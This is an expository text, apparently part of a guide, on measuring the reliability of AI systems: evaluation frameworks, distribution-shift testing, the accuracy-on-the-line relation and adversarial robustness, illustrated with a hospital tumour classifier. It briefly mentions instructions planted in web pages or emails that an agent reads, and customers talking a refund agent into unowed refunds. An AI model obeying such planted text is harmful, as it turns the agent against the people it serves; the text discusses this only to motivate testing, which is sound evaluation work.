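The HELM framework applies seven metrics to the same tasks wherever possible, so that a model's accuracy and calibration are measured on the same questions. The first round covered 30 models and 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about a passage or summarising news, and included 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. Before that, developers had tested the average model on only 18% of those scenarios.

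HELM is now a software package with newer tests. Its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists efficiency, bias and toxicity among the metrics. But one of the later leaderboards, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), compares models by a single mean score. Anyone who cites a HELM result should therefore check which metrics it is based on.

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues at Google and Oxford (2022) applied the engineering term "reliability" to models that classify images or text. They criticised earlier work for improving one skill at a time, often at the expense of others, and wanted a single model that did well on many kinds of task without adjustment for each. Their ten kinds of task fall into three areas: uncertainty (whether the model signals when it might be wrong), robust generalisation (whether it performs well on new data) and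 adaptation (how well it learns from a few new examples). Adaptation appears in none of the other four lists. A hospital would want to know about adaptation only if it planned to retrain the tumour classifier, for example on a few hundred of its own images.

For agents, Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in safety-critical industries (aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control) and found four recurring concerns.

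- Consistency means that a system behaves the same way when someone runs it again. US aviation rules, for example, require flight-critical software to be deterministic.
- Robustness means that performance falls gradually, not suddenly, when conditions worsen. Aircraft sensors undergo tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
- Predictability means that people can tell when a failure is likely. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail.
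- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that failures do limited harm. Aviation's very low target for catastrophic failures is an example.

The analogy is weakest for predictability. A regulator's model of reactor failures represents what engineers know about a machine, whereas Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent's own stated confidence matches its results. They accept that their four dimensions are one of many possible ways to divide reliability.

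Pan and colleagues keep all four dimensions and add two for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and how long that takes. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time, and whether an order to delete data actually removes it. They apply the dimensions to a system's reasoning as well as its answers, so an agent that reaches the right answer through an invented premise has still failed. They acknowledge that this is hard to check because a model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. For each dimension they offer sample questions, not a finished set of tests.

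### The dimensions beside an accuracy score

The table compares these dimensions with accuracy, which is in the first row. "All five" refers to the frameworks that list dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Data needed | Included by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | How often is the system right on cases like its training data? | Labelled cases from the same source as the training data | Corso and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, Tran and colleagues |
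| Robustness to changed conditions | How well does it perform when inputs or surroundings change? | Labelled cases from new sources, altered inputs or simulated faults | All five |
| Adversarial robustness | How well does it perform when someone tries to cause errors? | Labelled cases, a method of attack and many queries | Corso and colleagues |
| Calibration | When it is 90% confident, is it right 90% of the time? | A confidence and a right answer for each case | All five |
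| Discrimination | Is it less confident when it is wrong? | The same as for calibration | All except Corso and colleagues |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Does it flag inputs it wasn't built for? | Inputs known to lie outside its intended use | Corso and colleagues, Tran and colleagues |
| Performance across groups | Do some kinds of people or cases fare worse? | Group labels, or inputs rewritten to represent a group | Liang and colleagues, Tran and colleagues |
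| Consistency | Does the same task turn out the same way again? | Several runs of each task | Rabanser and colleagues, Pan and colleagues |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how much harm follows? | Records of its actions, a list of rules and a scale of severity | Rabanser and colleagues, Pan and colleagues |
| Recoverability | Can people stop and undo a failure? | Timed drills or incident records | Pan and colleagues |
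| Governability | Can people audit and constrain it? | Records of data, permissions and decisions | Pan and colleagues |
| Adaptation | How well does it learn from a few new examples? | Small sets of new training examples | Tran and colleagues |
| Bias and toxicity | Does its text contain stereotypes or abuse? | Samples of generated text | Liang and colleagues |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing does it use? | Measurements of running time and computing | Liang and colleagues |

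Two frameworks can include the same dimension and still measure different things. HELM measures robustness as accuracy on the worst of several slightly altered versions of a text, such as versions with typos. Corso and colleagues test it with data from new cameras, later years and other hospitals, and with artificially degraded images. Rabanser and colleagues rephrase instructions, rename database fields and make software tools fail. Robustness scores from different frameworks therefore aren't interchangeable.

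The gaps mostly reflect what each group could measure. Corso and colleagues leave out fairness, privacy and interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings), though they say assessors could add any of these they can quantify. Liang and colleagues don't test models on data from new sources because that requires knowing what a model was trained on, which many developers don't publish. They also leave out attacks, which take too many queries to run on 30 models. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks because their subject is ordinary variation and accidental faults. That is a serious omission for an agent that reads web pages or emails from strangers, because a stranger can plant instructions in them. Pan and colleagues don't treat resistance to attack as a separate dimension, but they include hostile conditions in their test plans.

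A claim of reliability covers a stated period, but four of the five frameworks score a system mainly on tests that take place before or outside its actual use. Only Pan and colleagues' method counts failures over months of operation. None of the five gives a general pass mark. Corso and colleagues explain that acceptable failure rates depend on the setting, since medicine tolerates far more failures than aviation when the alternative treatment is also risky.

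### Frameworks that prescribe a process

Some frameworks set out the steps of an assessment but don't specify which dimensions of reliability to measure. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) proposes one called SMART, an acronym for its five parts. The assessor works out the structure of the system, chooses metrics, analyses the causes of failure, assesses reliability with statistical models and plans tests that collect the data efficiently. Most of this comes from traditional reliability engineering. The first step is important because an assessor who has mapped a hospital's image archive and alarm software, for example, is much less likely to test only its tumour classifier.

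NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft, released for comment in August 2026, that covers AI systems from simple statistical models to agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", from Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate.

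A hospital assessing the tumour classifier might first state its aim as finding more tumours without giving radiologists more work. It would then choose measures of both, such as the miss rate and the minutes radiologists spend on each image, and would include accuracy only if it served the aim. After running the tests, the hospital would consider whether the results support using the classifier in its own wards.

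Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes the absence of a standard test. He notes that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. But he gives little weight to the drawbacks of letting vendors design their own assessments. Buyers can't compare the results, and each vendor could choose the measures on which its product does best. A buyer can avoid this by writing the aims and measures before any vendor runs a test.

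### The study of more than 500 models

Testing one dimension would be enough if they all rose and fell together. Corso and colleagues examined whether they do, using 521 image models. They took 234 from WILDS, a public benchmark built around real changes in data, and trained the other 287 themselves.

The models performed three tasks. In iWildCam, they identified 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs came from cameras absent from the training data. In FMoW, they sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. In Camelyon17, they checked microscope images of lymph node tissue for breast cancer that had spread there, with training images from three hospitals and test images from two others.

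The researchers scored each model on each of the five properties. For distribution shift, they averaged results over two real changes and one artificial one, in which they degraded the images. For adversarial robustness, they ran four kinds of attack that could change each colour value in an image by at most 3 steps out of 255, which is hard for a person to notice. For out-of-distribution detection, they mixed in images from the other tasks, images from another dataset and random noise. Telling a wildlife photograph from a tissue sample is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar type of tumour, so high scores on this test are weak evidence that a model would detect the cases a hospital would worry about.

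The researchers then compared every pair of properties using R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Most values were below 0.2, so they concluded that the five properties are largely independent and that a good score on one gives little assurance about the rest.

There were exceptions. On all three tasks, models that were more robust to distribution shift tended to be better calibrated, mainly because of the fine-tuned models, which had learned from a large, general image collection before training on the task. Accuracy on familiar data was weakly and negatively related to adversarial robustness. Out-of-distribution detection was related to several other properties on the satellite images, and accuracy was related to calibration on the tissue images.

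### Training methods that raised one property or several

Results from the same models show how developers can improve a weak score. Adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model during training so that it learns to resist, was the only method that consistently gave high adversarial robustness. On the wildlife images, it somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy and robustness to new cameras. On the tissue images, it made little difference, perhaps because those models already resisted attacks fairly well. Temperature scaling also improved a single property, calibration, in nearly every case. It divides a classifier's raw outputs by one number, chosen on held-back data, before turning them into confidences. This doesn't change the classifier's answers, so accuracy stays the same.

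Three other methods raised several properties at once. Corso and colleagues average the five properties into an overall score from 0 to 1. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, raised the score by about 0.12 and improved every property except out-of-distribution detection. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and fine-tuning each raised it by about 0.08. CSET's summary of the study says that augmentation brought no clear improvement in calibration, but the paper reports the largest gains there.

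Those gains come from comparing the best model in each group with the best ordinary model. Groups in which the researchers tried more variations had more chances to produce an unusually good model, so the figures probably overstate the gains of the larger groups. The researchers also tuned the weights of each ensemble on held-back data. For an "ensemble" of one model, this tuning is the same as temperature scaling, so some of the ensembles' improvement in calibration would have been possible without combining models.

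A method that does well on average can still fail on a particular task. On the tissue images, fine-tuned models were much easier to attack than the ordinary ones. Methods that use subgroup information during training were designed to improve robustness to new data, but they did not do so consistently. A developer's account of how a model was trained is therefore a poor substitute for testing the property in question.

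### How independent the properties are

The low R² values partly reflect how the researchers calculated robustness, which they defined as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy on familiar data. Suppose four classifiers score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on familiar images, and 48%, 56%, 64% and 72% on images from a new site. The two sets of accuracies are perfectly correlated. But each classifier keeps 80% of its accuracy, so all four have a robustness of 0.8, and knowing a classifier's accuracy doesn't help predict its robustness. In the study, the raw accuracies roughly followed a straight line on the wildlife and satellite images, but not on the tissue images.

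Dividing accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy can also make more accurate classifiers look less robust. If two classifiers get the same number of images right under attack, the one with the higher ordinary accuracy has the lower ratio. This may explain some of the apparent conflict between accuracy and adversarial robustness, although earlier studies had reported a similar conflict.

The researchers also sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its scores, to remove correlations caused by the methods themselves. This is sensible for testing whether two properties are inherently connected, but it also removes differences that matter to a buyer. Fine-tuned models did better than ordinary ones on several properties at once, which would be useful for a hospital to know when choosing between a fine-tuned classifier and one trained from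 scratch.

Small samples may have weakened the correlations further, because random error makes a real relation look weaker than it is. The attack test used 128 images per model, which gives a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points. An R² of 0.2 also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, so the relation is stronger than it may appear.

Studies that used raw scores found much stronger links. Liang and colleagues report strong correlations between accuracy, robustness and fairness across their 30 language models, partly because they measure robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered versions of the same questions. Tran and colleagues compared their image models' reliability scores with training loss, the error a model is trained to reduce, on a very large general image collection. Lower loss went with better scores, with correlations of about 0.97 for robust generalisation,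 0.98 for adaptation and 0.76 for uncertainty. Their models were variations on one basic design in several sizes, and the larger ones did better overall, so size alone could explain much of the pattern.

Calibration is the property that most often varies independently of the others. In the Plex experiments, general training was strongly linked to reliability except on the two measures of whether confidence matches or tracks correctness. Tran and colleagues found that loss on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted robustness well but was almost unrelated to the uncertainty score. In HELM, more accurate models had worse calibration on one set of multiple-choice questions and better calibration on another.

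So accuracy predicts fairly well which of several very different models will be more accurate under mild changes, but it predicts poorly how much accuracy a particular model will lose and whether its confidence can be trusted. Even when the correlation is strong, some models can lose much of their accuracy. One language model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest score in HELM on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the testers introduced typos and similar changes.

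Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration and safety had improved noticeably while consistency had improved little. This is consistent with the claim that dimensions can move separately, but it doesn't replicate the Corso study, because the systems were agents, the dimensions were different, and the robustness scores were again ratios to ordinary accuracy. The fine-tuned models in the Corso study may be a better guide to current image classifiers, since developers now often start from a pretrained model. More of the properties rose together among those models, so the properties could be less independent in today's systems than the headline result suggests.

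### Underspecification

Corso and colleagues propose that underspecification explains the low correlations. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. A modern neural network has so many adjustable numbers that many different settings fit the training data about equally well. Small details, such as the random starting values, can determine which of these settings training reaches. The resulting models agree on familiar cases, where the data constrained them, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

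A developer could train the tumour classifier twice, changing only the random starting values, and get two copies that both reach 95% on the test set, even though one has learned mostly from tissue texture and the other relies partly on the scanner's corner mark. At a fourth hospital, the first copy might do nearly as well as before and the second much worse.

Underspecification would explain why a model's other properties can still vary when it is chosen for its accuracy. The correlations don't prove underspecification, because ratios, group averages and small samples also lower them. A more direct test is to train many copies of a model that differ only in their random starting values and measure how much each property varies among them. According to Corso and colleagues, D'Amour's group found that models from nearly identical training could differ in robustness in ways their test scores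 didn't show.

If that is right, a developer choosing among equally accurate models should first compare them on the other properties. A developer who retrains a model using the same procedure should also repeat the tests, because the new copy may have learned a different solution even if its accuracy is unchanged.

### Choosing dimensions for a particular system

The failures rated severe in the failure mode and effects analysis are a good starting point for choosing measures. When the tumour classifier is used with a new scanner, the relevant measures are robustness to new data and out-of-distribution detection. For confident wrong answers, they are calibration and discrimination. The high error rate among patients under 40 is a reason to report results separately by age. When a report is attached to the wrong patient, the useful measure is recoverability, meaning how quickly staff notice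 the mistake and reach both patients.

Other dimensions matter less in that hospital. CSET considers adversarial robustness less applicable to medical imaging than to content moderation, where people have an obvious reason to fool the system. Measuring consistency between runs also adds little if the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. It would be more useful to check whether two scans of the same patient, taken minutes apart, get the same answer.

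An agent that issues refunds for an airline needs nearly the opposite selection. It should treat the same request the same way each time, stay within its permissions and leave records that let staff reverse a wrong payment. Customers may try to talk it into refunds they aren't owed, so the assessor has to add tests of deliberate attacks to Rabanser and colleagues' dimensions. If a person approves every refund, the requirements can be looser. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should rise with autonomy, since an assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be useful to someone who checks its work. They also note that following the same steps every time is valuable where auditors must retrace them, but may be undesirable in creative work.

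Limited access also narrows the choice. A hospital that buys a classifier as a sealed product can measure accuracy on its own images, and calibration if the product displays confidence scores. It can't tell which of its images resemble the training data unless the vendor says where those data came from. That information is easier to request before signing a contract.

Each added dimension also needs its own data. About 1,800 images are enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within one percentage point, so the same precision at each of three new hospitals takes at least 5,400 images, and more if accuracy there is lower. Before paying for them, the assessor should write down what result would change the decision to use the system. If no plausible result would, the money is better spent on another dimension. The assessment should still list whatever it leaves out and why, because 95% accuracy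 doesn't show whether the model is excellent or dangerous on a property that nobody measured.

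## Testing on data from new sites, later dates and altered inputs

A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Assessors measure how much accuracy a system loses under a shift by testing it on data that differ from the training data in known ways, such as images from another hospital or a later year.

### Three kinds of shift

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies distribution shifts by which probabilities change.

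- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. A hospital buys a scanner with lower contrast, so every image looks different, but the same patients have tumours.
- In label shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. The tumour classifier moves from a cancer clinic, where half the images show a tumour, to a screening programme, where one in 100 does.
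- In concept shift, the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), changes. Doctors decide that a certain slow-growing lump no longer counts as a tumour, so an old image gets a new label.

An assessor can often calculate the effect of label shift by reweighting the old results, as with an operational profile. Suppose 400 of the classifier's 500 errors are missed tumours and 100 are false alarms, so that it gets 92% of tumour images and 98% of healthy images right. In the screening programme its accuracy would be 0.01 × 92% + 0.99 × 98%, or 97.9%, which is higher than before although the classifier is the same.

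Testing for covariate shift requires new images, while testing for concept shift requires new labels, since the images may look the same as before. The Epic sepsis model's scores, for example, changed with the definition of sepsis. A move to a new hospital usually involves all three kinds of shift, so most evaluators first test on data from a new place or date and then look for the cause of any change in performance.

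### Holding out whole sites and later periods

The easiest test to run uses data the developer already has. With images from three hospitals, the developer can train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each hospital has been the test set once. The data must be split by hospital, because if the developer shuffles all the images together first, every hospital will end up in both the training and test sets, and the score won't measure how well the system works at unfamiliar hospitals.

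Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, tested ten foundation models (large models that others adapt to particular tasks) on microscope slides. They compared a shuffled split with splits that held out whole medical centres or whole scanners. Where a centre had scanned the same tissue on two machines, they kept the second copy out of the training set. Every model distinguished bowel tumours from benign tissue almost perfectly, even on slides from unfamiliar sources. On the harder task of sorting breast tissue into four types, the shuffled split overestimated performance. Performance fell more with unfamiliar scanners than with unfamiliar centres, and most of the loss came in classifying epithelium, the tissue in which the models had to tell invasive growth from non-invasive.

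In a time hold-out, the developer trains on images taken before a certain date and tests on later ones. This imitates deployment better than testing on a random mix of years.

A held-out site no longer counts as new once someone has used its results to make choices about the model. If a developer tries 20 versions of a classifier and keeps the one that does best at the third hospital, that hospital's score is too optimistic. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) avoid this by choosing settings on one set of new sources and testing on another. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) recommends several test sources and more care over pretraining, the general training that precedes training on the task. Pretraining data may include some of the test data. Akebli and Della Mea acknowledge this risk for their breast slides, some of which come from a public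 archive that model developers often use.

Even if it has older data, a hospital needs to test the system on images from the site where it will be used. The hospital should collect these images in the order they arrive, because staff who choose examples by hand may leave out the blurred and ambiguous ones. If the system is 85.5% accurate on 1,000 independent images, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, which applies only to that hospital.

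### Telling a shift from a harder set of cases

The table gives the accuracy of standard models on four of the ten WILDS datasets.

| Task | What is new in the test | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in lymph node tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Country | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use, in the worst-scoring region | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
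| Completing method and class names in code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

These results date from around 2021, and Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out several others, including one of driving scenes from different places, because the change made little difference. The table therefore shows that ordinary changes can cause large losses, but not how large the typical loss is.

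A drop can also occur because the new cases are harder for any model. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to find. To separate the two explanations, Koh and colleagues recommend training a second model on a mixture of old and new data, then testing both models on the same new data. Ideally, the second model would be trained only on data from the new source, but most of their datasets were too limited for that. Even the mixture was impractical for some datasets. The Camelyon17 figures compare results on images from different hospitals, so the drop may partly reflect harder images.

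Suppose the tumour classifier's accuracy at a fourth hospital is 85.5%. The developer trains a second copy on images from all four hospitals, keeping the total number of images the same, and tests it on the fourth hospital's remaining images. If the copy scores 94%, the first classifier's accuracy was lower mainly because it hadn't been trained on that hospital's images, and adding some would help. If the copy scores 87%, the accuracy was lower mainly because the images are harder to classify. Patients are equally at risk in both cases, so the hospital should use 85.5% when deciding whether to buy the classifier as it stands.

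The same comparison works for language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) builds 192 pairs of datasets from real users' prompts and compares models fine-tuned on the kind of prompt used in the test with models fine-tuned on a different kind.

### Adding noise, blur and other changes

In a corruption test, the assessor takes existing test images, adds noise or blur, and keeps the old labels. This takes little effort and isolates one cause at a time. The assessor should use several strengths of corruption to see whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses at some point. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for instance, applies cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to satellite images at three levels of severity.

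Changes made to test inputs should also match what happens in practice. Pathologists dye tissue before looking at it, and the colours vary between laboratories. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) measured the colours and intensities produced by 11 staining methods and seven scanners. They then recoloured slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer to imitate four of the extremes, without changing the shapes in the tissue.

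They ran 306 models that predict a genetic feature of the tumour. Each model's highest and lowest AUC across the original and recoloured slides differed by between 0.007 and 0.079. Models with a higher AUC on the original slides tended to be slightly more stable, but the correlation between that AUC and the size of the difference was only −0.28, so someone who chose the model with the best AUC could easily have ended up with an unstable one.

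Another way to isolate a cause is to scan the same tissue on different machines. *SCORPION* (2025) is a dataset of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. If a model's answer changes between scans of one sample, the scanner must be responsible.

*Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) tested a model that identifies how a laboratory preserved its tissue. Accuracy was 89% on the original scanner, 81% on another model from the same manufacturer, and 56% and 50% on scanners from two other manufacturers. The paper attributes the drop to the scanners, but the slides also came from different institutions, so the scanners may not be the only cause. The AUC on the last two sets was still 0.72, which means the model's scores still partly separated the preservation methods. Part of the loss may have come from a cut-off that didn't suit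 the new images, which is much easier to fix than a model that has learned the wrong features.

Good results under one kind of change are only weak evidence that a model will do well under another. Among the models that Corso and colleagues compared, accuracy under each shift was more closely related to accuracy on familiar data than to accuracy under the other shifts. Koh and colleagues cite models that handled corrupted images but not images from a different dataset, and a training method that helped on standard photographs but consistently made results worse on satellite images. A test on noisy inputs is therefore a useful addition to a test on data from a new hospital, but can't replace it.

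### Robustness ratios

For the tumour classifier, the ratios that Corso and colleagues average into a robustness score might look like this.

| Test images | Accuracy | Ratio to 95% | Errors in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three hospitals | 95% | 1.00 | 500 |
| New hospital | 85.5% | 0.90 | 1,450 |
| Older scanner | 76% | 0.80 | 2,400 |
| Mild added noise | 90.25% | 0.95 | 975 |

The mean of the three shifted ratios is 0.88. This would badly mislead a clinic that owns only the older scanner, since the classifier gets almost a quarter of that scanner's images wrong. The mean also depends on which tests the assessor includes. Adding five more mild corruptions with a ratio of 0.95 each would raise it to 0.925 without any change to the classifier. An assessor should report each shift separately, with the actual accuracy beside the ratio.

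A bad model can also have a high ratio. A classifier that falls from 60% on familiar images to 57% under every shift has a ratio of 0.95, well above the tumour classifier's 0.88. But the tumour classifier's worst result in the table is 16 points higher than the other's best. Labelling images by coin toss has an expected accuracy of 50% on any of these test sets, and so a perfect ratio of 1.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) tests models that predict the paths of road users. It ranks them by the quality of their predictions under shift and, separately, by how little they deteriorate, and the two rankings are nearly opposite. A naive reference method deteriorated least, although its predictions were much worse overall. AutoBot, the model with the best collision rate, had a comparatively large relative deterioration.

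### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models to see how reliably accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data. A reliable link would make much of this testing unnecessary. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts from familiar to new data, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, and 99.7% on a new version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it.

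The line is straight only after a transformation. Percentages bunch up near 100, so Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy to a probit, written Φ⁻¹, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 95% becomes 1.64. The relation is then:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Suppose a is 0.7 and b is 0 for tumour classifiers at the fourth hospital. A model with 95% accuracy on familiar images has a probit of 1.64, which becomes 1.15 there, giving a predicted accuracy of 87.5%. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar images would fall to 81.5%.

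Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. The tumour classifier scored 85.5% at the new hospital, so its effective robustness is −2 percentage points, slightly worse than normal for a model of its accuracy. The line predicts 57% for a model with 60% accuracy, so the weak classifier would have an effective robustness of zero despite its high ratio of 0.95. This makes effective robustness a fairer way to compare training methods than a ratio, but it requires results from many other models and doesn't show whether a model is good enough to use.

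Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears. In their model, each image is a long list of numbers. Tumour images scatter around one central point, healthy images scatter around the opposite point, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where m is the distance from either centre to the boundary and σ is the spread of the images. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. When the list is very long, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary, so the push hardly changes the centres' distance from it. The new accuracy is then about Φ(αm/γσ). Every classifier's probit changes by the same factor, α/γ, so the points form a line.

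The theory also suggests that the line should fail when a shift's direction is far from random for some classifiers. For example, if a shift removes the corner mark that some tumour classifiers rely on, those classifiers will lose more accuracy than the others. The fit also depends on the type of noise. When Miller and colleagues added noise that was independent in every pixel, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation between models, compared with 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

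### When the relation is weak or reversed

Camelyon17, the tissue dataset in WILDS, is an exception that matters for hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the unfamiliar hospital. The spread remained when they averaged ten training runs of each model, and strong data augmentation only reduced it.

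On the same dataset, models with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals can even have lower accuracy at the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten copies of a network and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each for different lengths of time. For almost every copy, the two accuracies tended to move in opposite directions as training continued. The pattern was clearer when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted all ten copies on one chart and included only models with the same training time, which may be why earlier studies missed it. A developer who uses accuracy at the familiar hospitals to decide when to stop training could therefore make the classifier less accurate at new hospitals.

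A chart of several candidate models can help an assessor choose what to do next. The first two columns below follow Teney and colleagues.

| Pattern among the models | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | The shift is mild | Use familiar accuracy for a shortlist, then measure the loss |
| Accuracy on new data varies widely with no clear trend | The training data allow several solutions, and only some carry over | Test every candidate on new data |
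| Every model does badly on new data | The shift is severe | Collect local training data or exclude the site |
| One accuracy rises as the other falls | Models use clues that mislead on the new data | Choose between models using data from new sites |

A strong overall correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also hide the opposite trend in part of the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched test sets for large groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. For 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the overall correlation was 0.86, but in a group of 55,000 it was −0.60. They found similar groups containing about 25% and 40% of the images from the two unfamiliar Camelyon17 hospitals.

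Anyone who searches for a negative correlation may find one by luck, so the researchers chose the images using some models and checked the result on others. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of images and was almost absent in the images that most models got wrong. These checks make luck an unlikely explanation. But a negative correlation shows only that the ranking of models reverses, and the models might still do fairly well on the chosen images.

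Many benchmarks may show accuracy on new data rising steadily with accuracy on familiar data because they leave out the most harmful shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading test sets don't break the misleading associations that models learn. If every hospital in a benchmark scanned its cancer patients on a machine that left a mark on the image, a model that relied on the mark would do well at all of them. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that disrupt such associations naturally, such as a pandemic. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

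### Whether large pretrained models have solved the problem

Pretraining on slides from many laboratories exposes a model to many stains and scanners. Recent evidence from pathology suggests that this helps the model handle new ones but does not eliminate the loss of accuracy. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. The foundation models beat an older network on slides from elsewhere, but even the best of them lost 6–10% in accuracy. Adding a small number of outside slides to the classifier's training data greatly reduced the loss, which is encouraging for hospitals that can label a few of their own slides.

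*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten pathology foundation models tested strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. Their internal representations predicted the centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with slides of another cancer from the same centre.

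The paper introduced a robustness index, which compares the influence of biology with that of the medical centre. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the index measures whether the slides a model treats as most similar share a tissue type or a centre. Kömen and colleagues later compared 20 models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust, as summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising the colours and correcting the representations for differences between centres didn't remove the loss of accuracy.

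More pretraining data therefore seems to help, but the size of a training set is poor evidence that a model will work at a particular hospital. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen similarly criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Akebli and Della Mea's results suggest that whether a model will work also depends on the task, since the same ten models had almost no trouble with one task but clear trouble with the other.

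### Estimating accuracy without labels

New hospitals usually have plenty of images but few labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate accuracy using only unlabelled images from the new site. The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which doesn't require labels. When models' accuracy on new data has a strong linear relationship with their accuracy on familiar data, agreement between models on new data also has a linear relationship with their agreement on familiar data, with almost the same slope and intercept.

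To use the method on the tumour classifier, a developer would train several similar models and record how often each pair agrees on familiar images and on images from the new hospital. The developer would then convert these rates to probits, fit a line to them, and use the line to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new hospital's images from its 95% accuracy on familiar ones. If the slope were 0.7 and the intercept 0, the estimate would be 87.5%, fairly close to the true 85.5%.

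The method works badly where the accuracy line is weak, as it is on Camelyon17. Agreement is usually scattered in those cases too, which gives some warning. But if all the models learned to rely on the same corner mark, they could agree with one another and all be wrong. Labelling 200 randomly chosen images would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points and wouldn't depend on the line. A hospital that can afford 200 labels should get them, and use the agreement method to decide which of many sites to check first.

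### Measuring adversarial robustness

Noise and new scanners aren't trying to cause errors, but people sometimes are. Any classifier will fail if someone can replace the whole image, so a test of adversarial robustness has to limit the alteration. A common limit applies to each colour value separately:

|new value − old value| ≤ ε, for every value in the image

Corso and colleagues set ε to 3 out of 255, which is small enough that an image's right answer shouldn't change.

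A standard test suite runs several automated attacks within this limit and reports the share of images that the model still gets right. Corso and colleagues used the same suite of four attacks as RobustBench, a public ranking of models. The attacks have no settings for the tester to adjust, which makes results easier to compare and prevents a developer from choosing weak settings. The score is still only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible alteration, because a better attack might find errors that these four missed. A report should state the limit, the suite, the number of images, and the accuracy with and without attacks.

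Suppose the tumour classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 38% under this test, a ratio of 0.40. An accuracy of 38% is worse than tossing a coin, which is possible because the attacks search for changes that produce wrong answers. The 90.25% accuracy with mild random noise is a much better guide to how often slightly noisy images will cause errors. The score also excludes other alterations, such as cropping an image or covering part of it.

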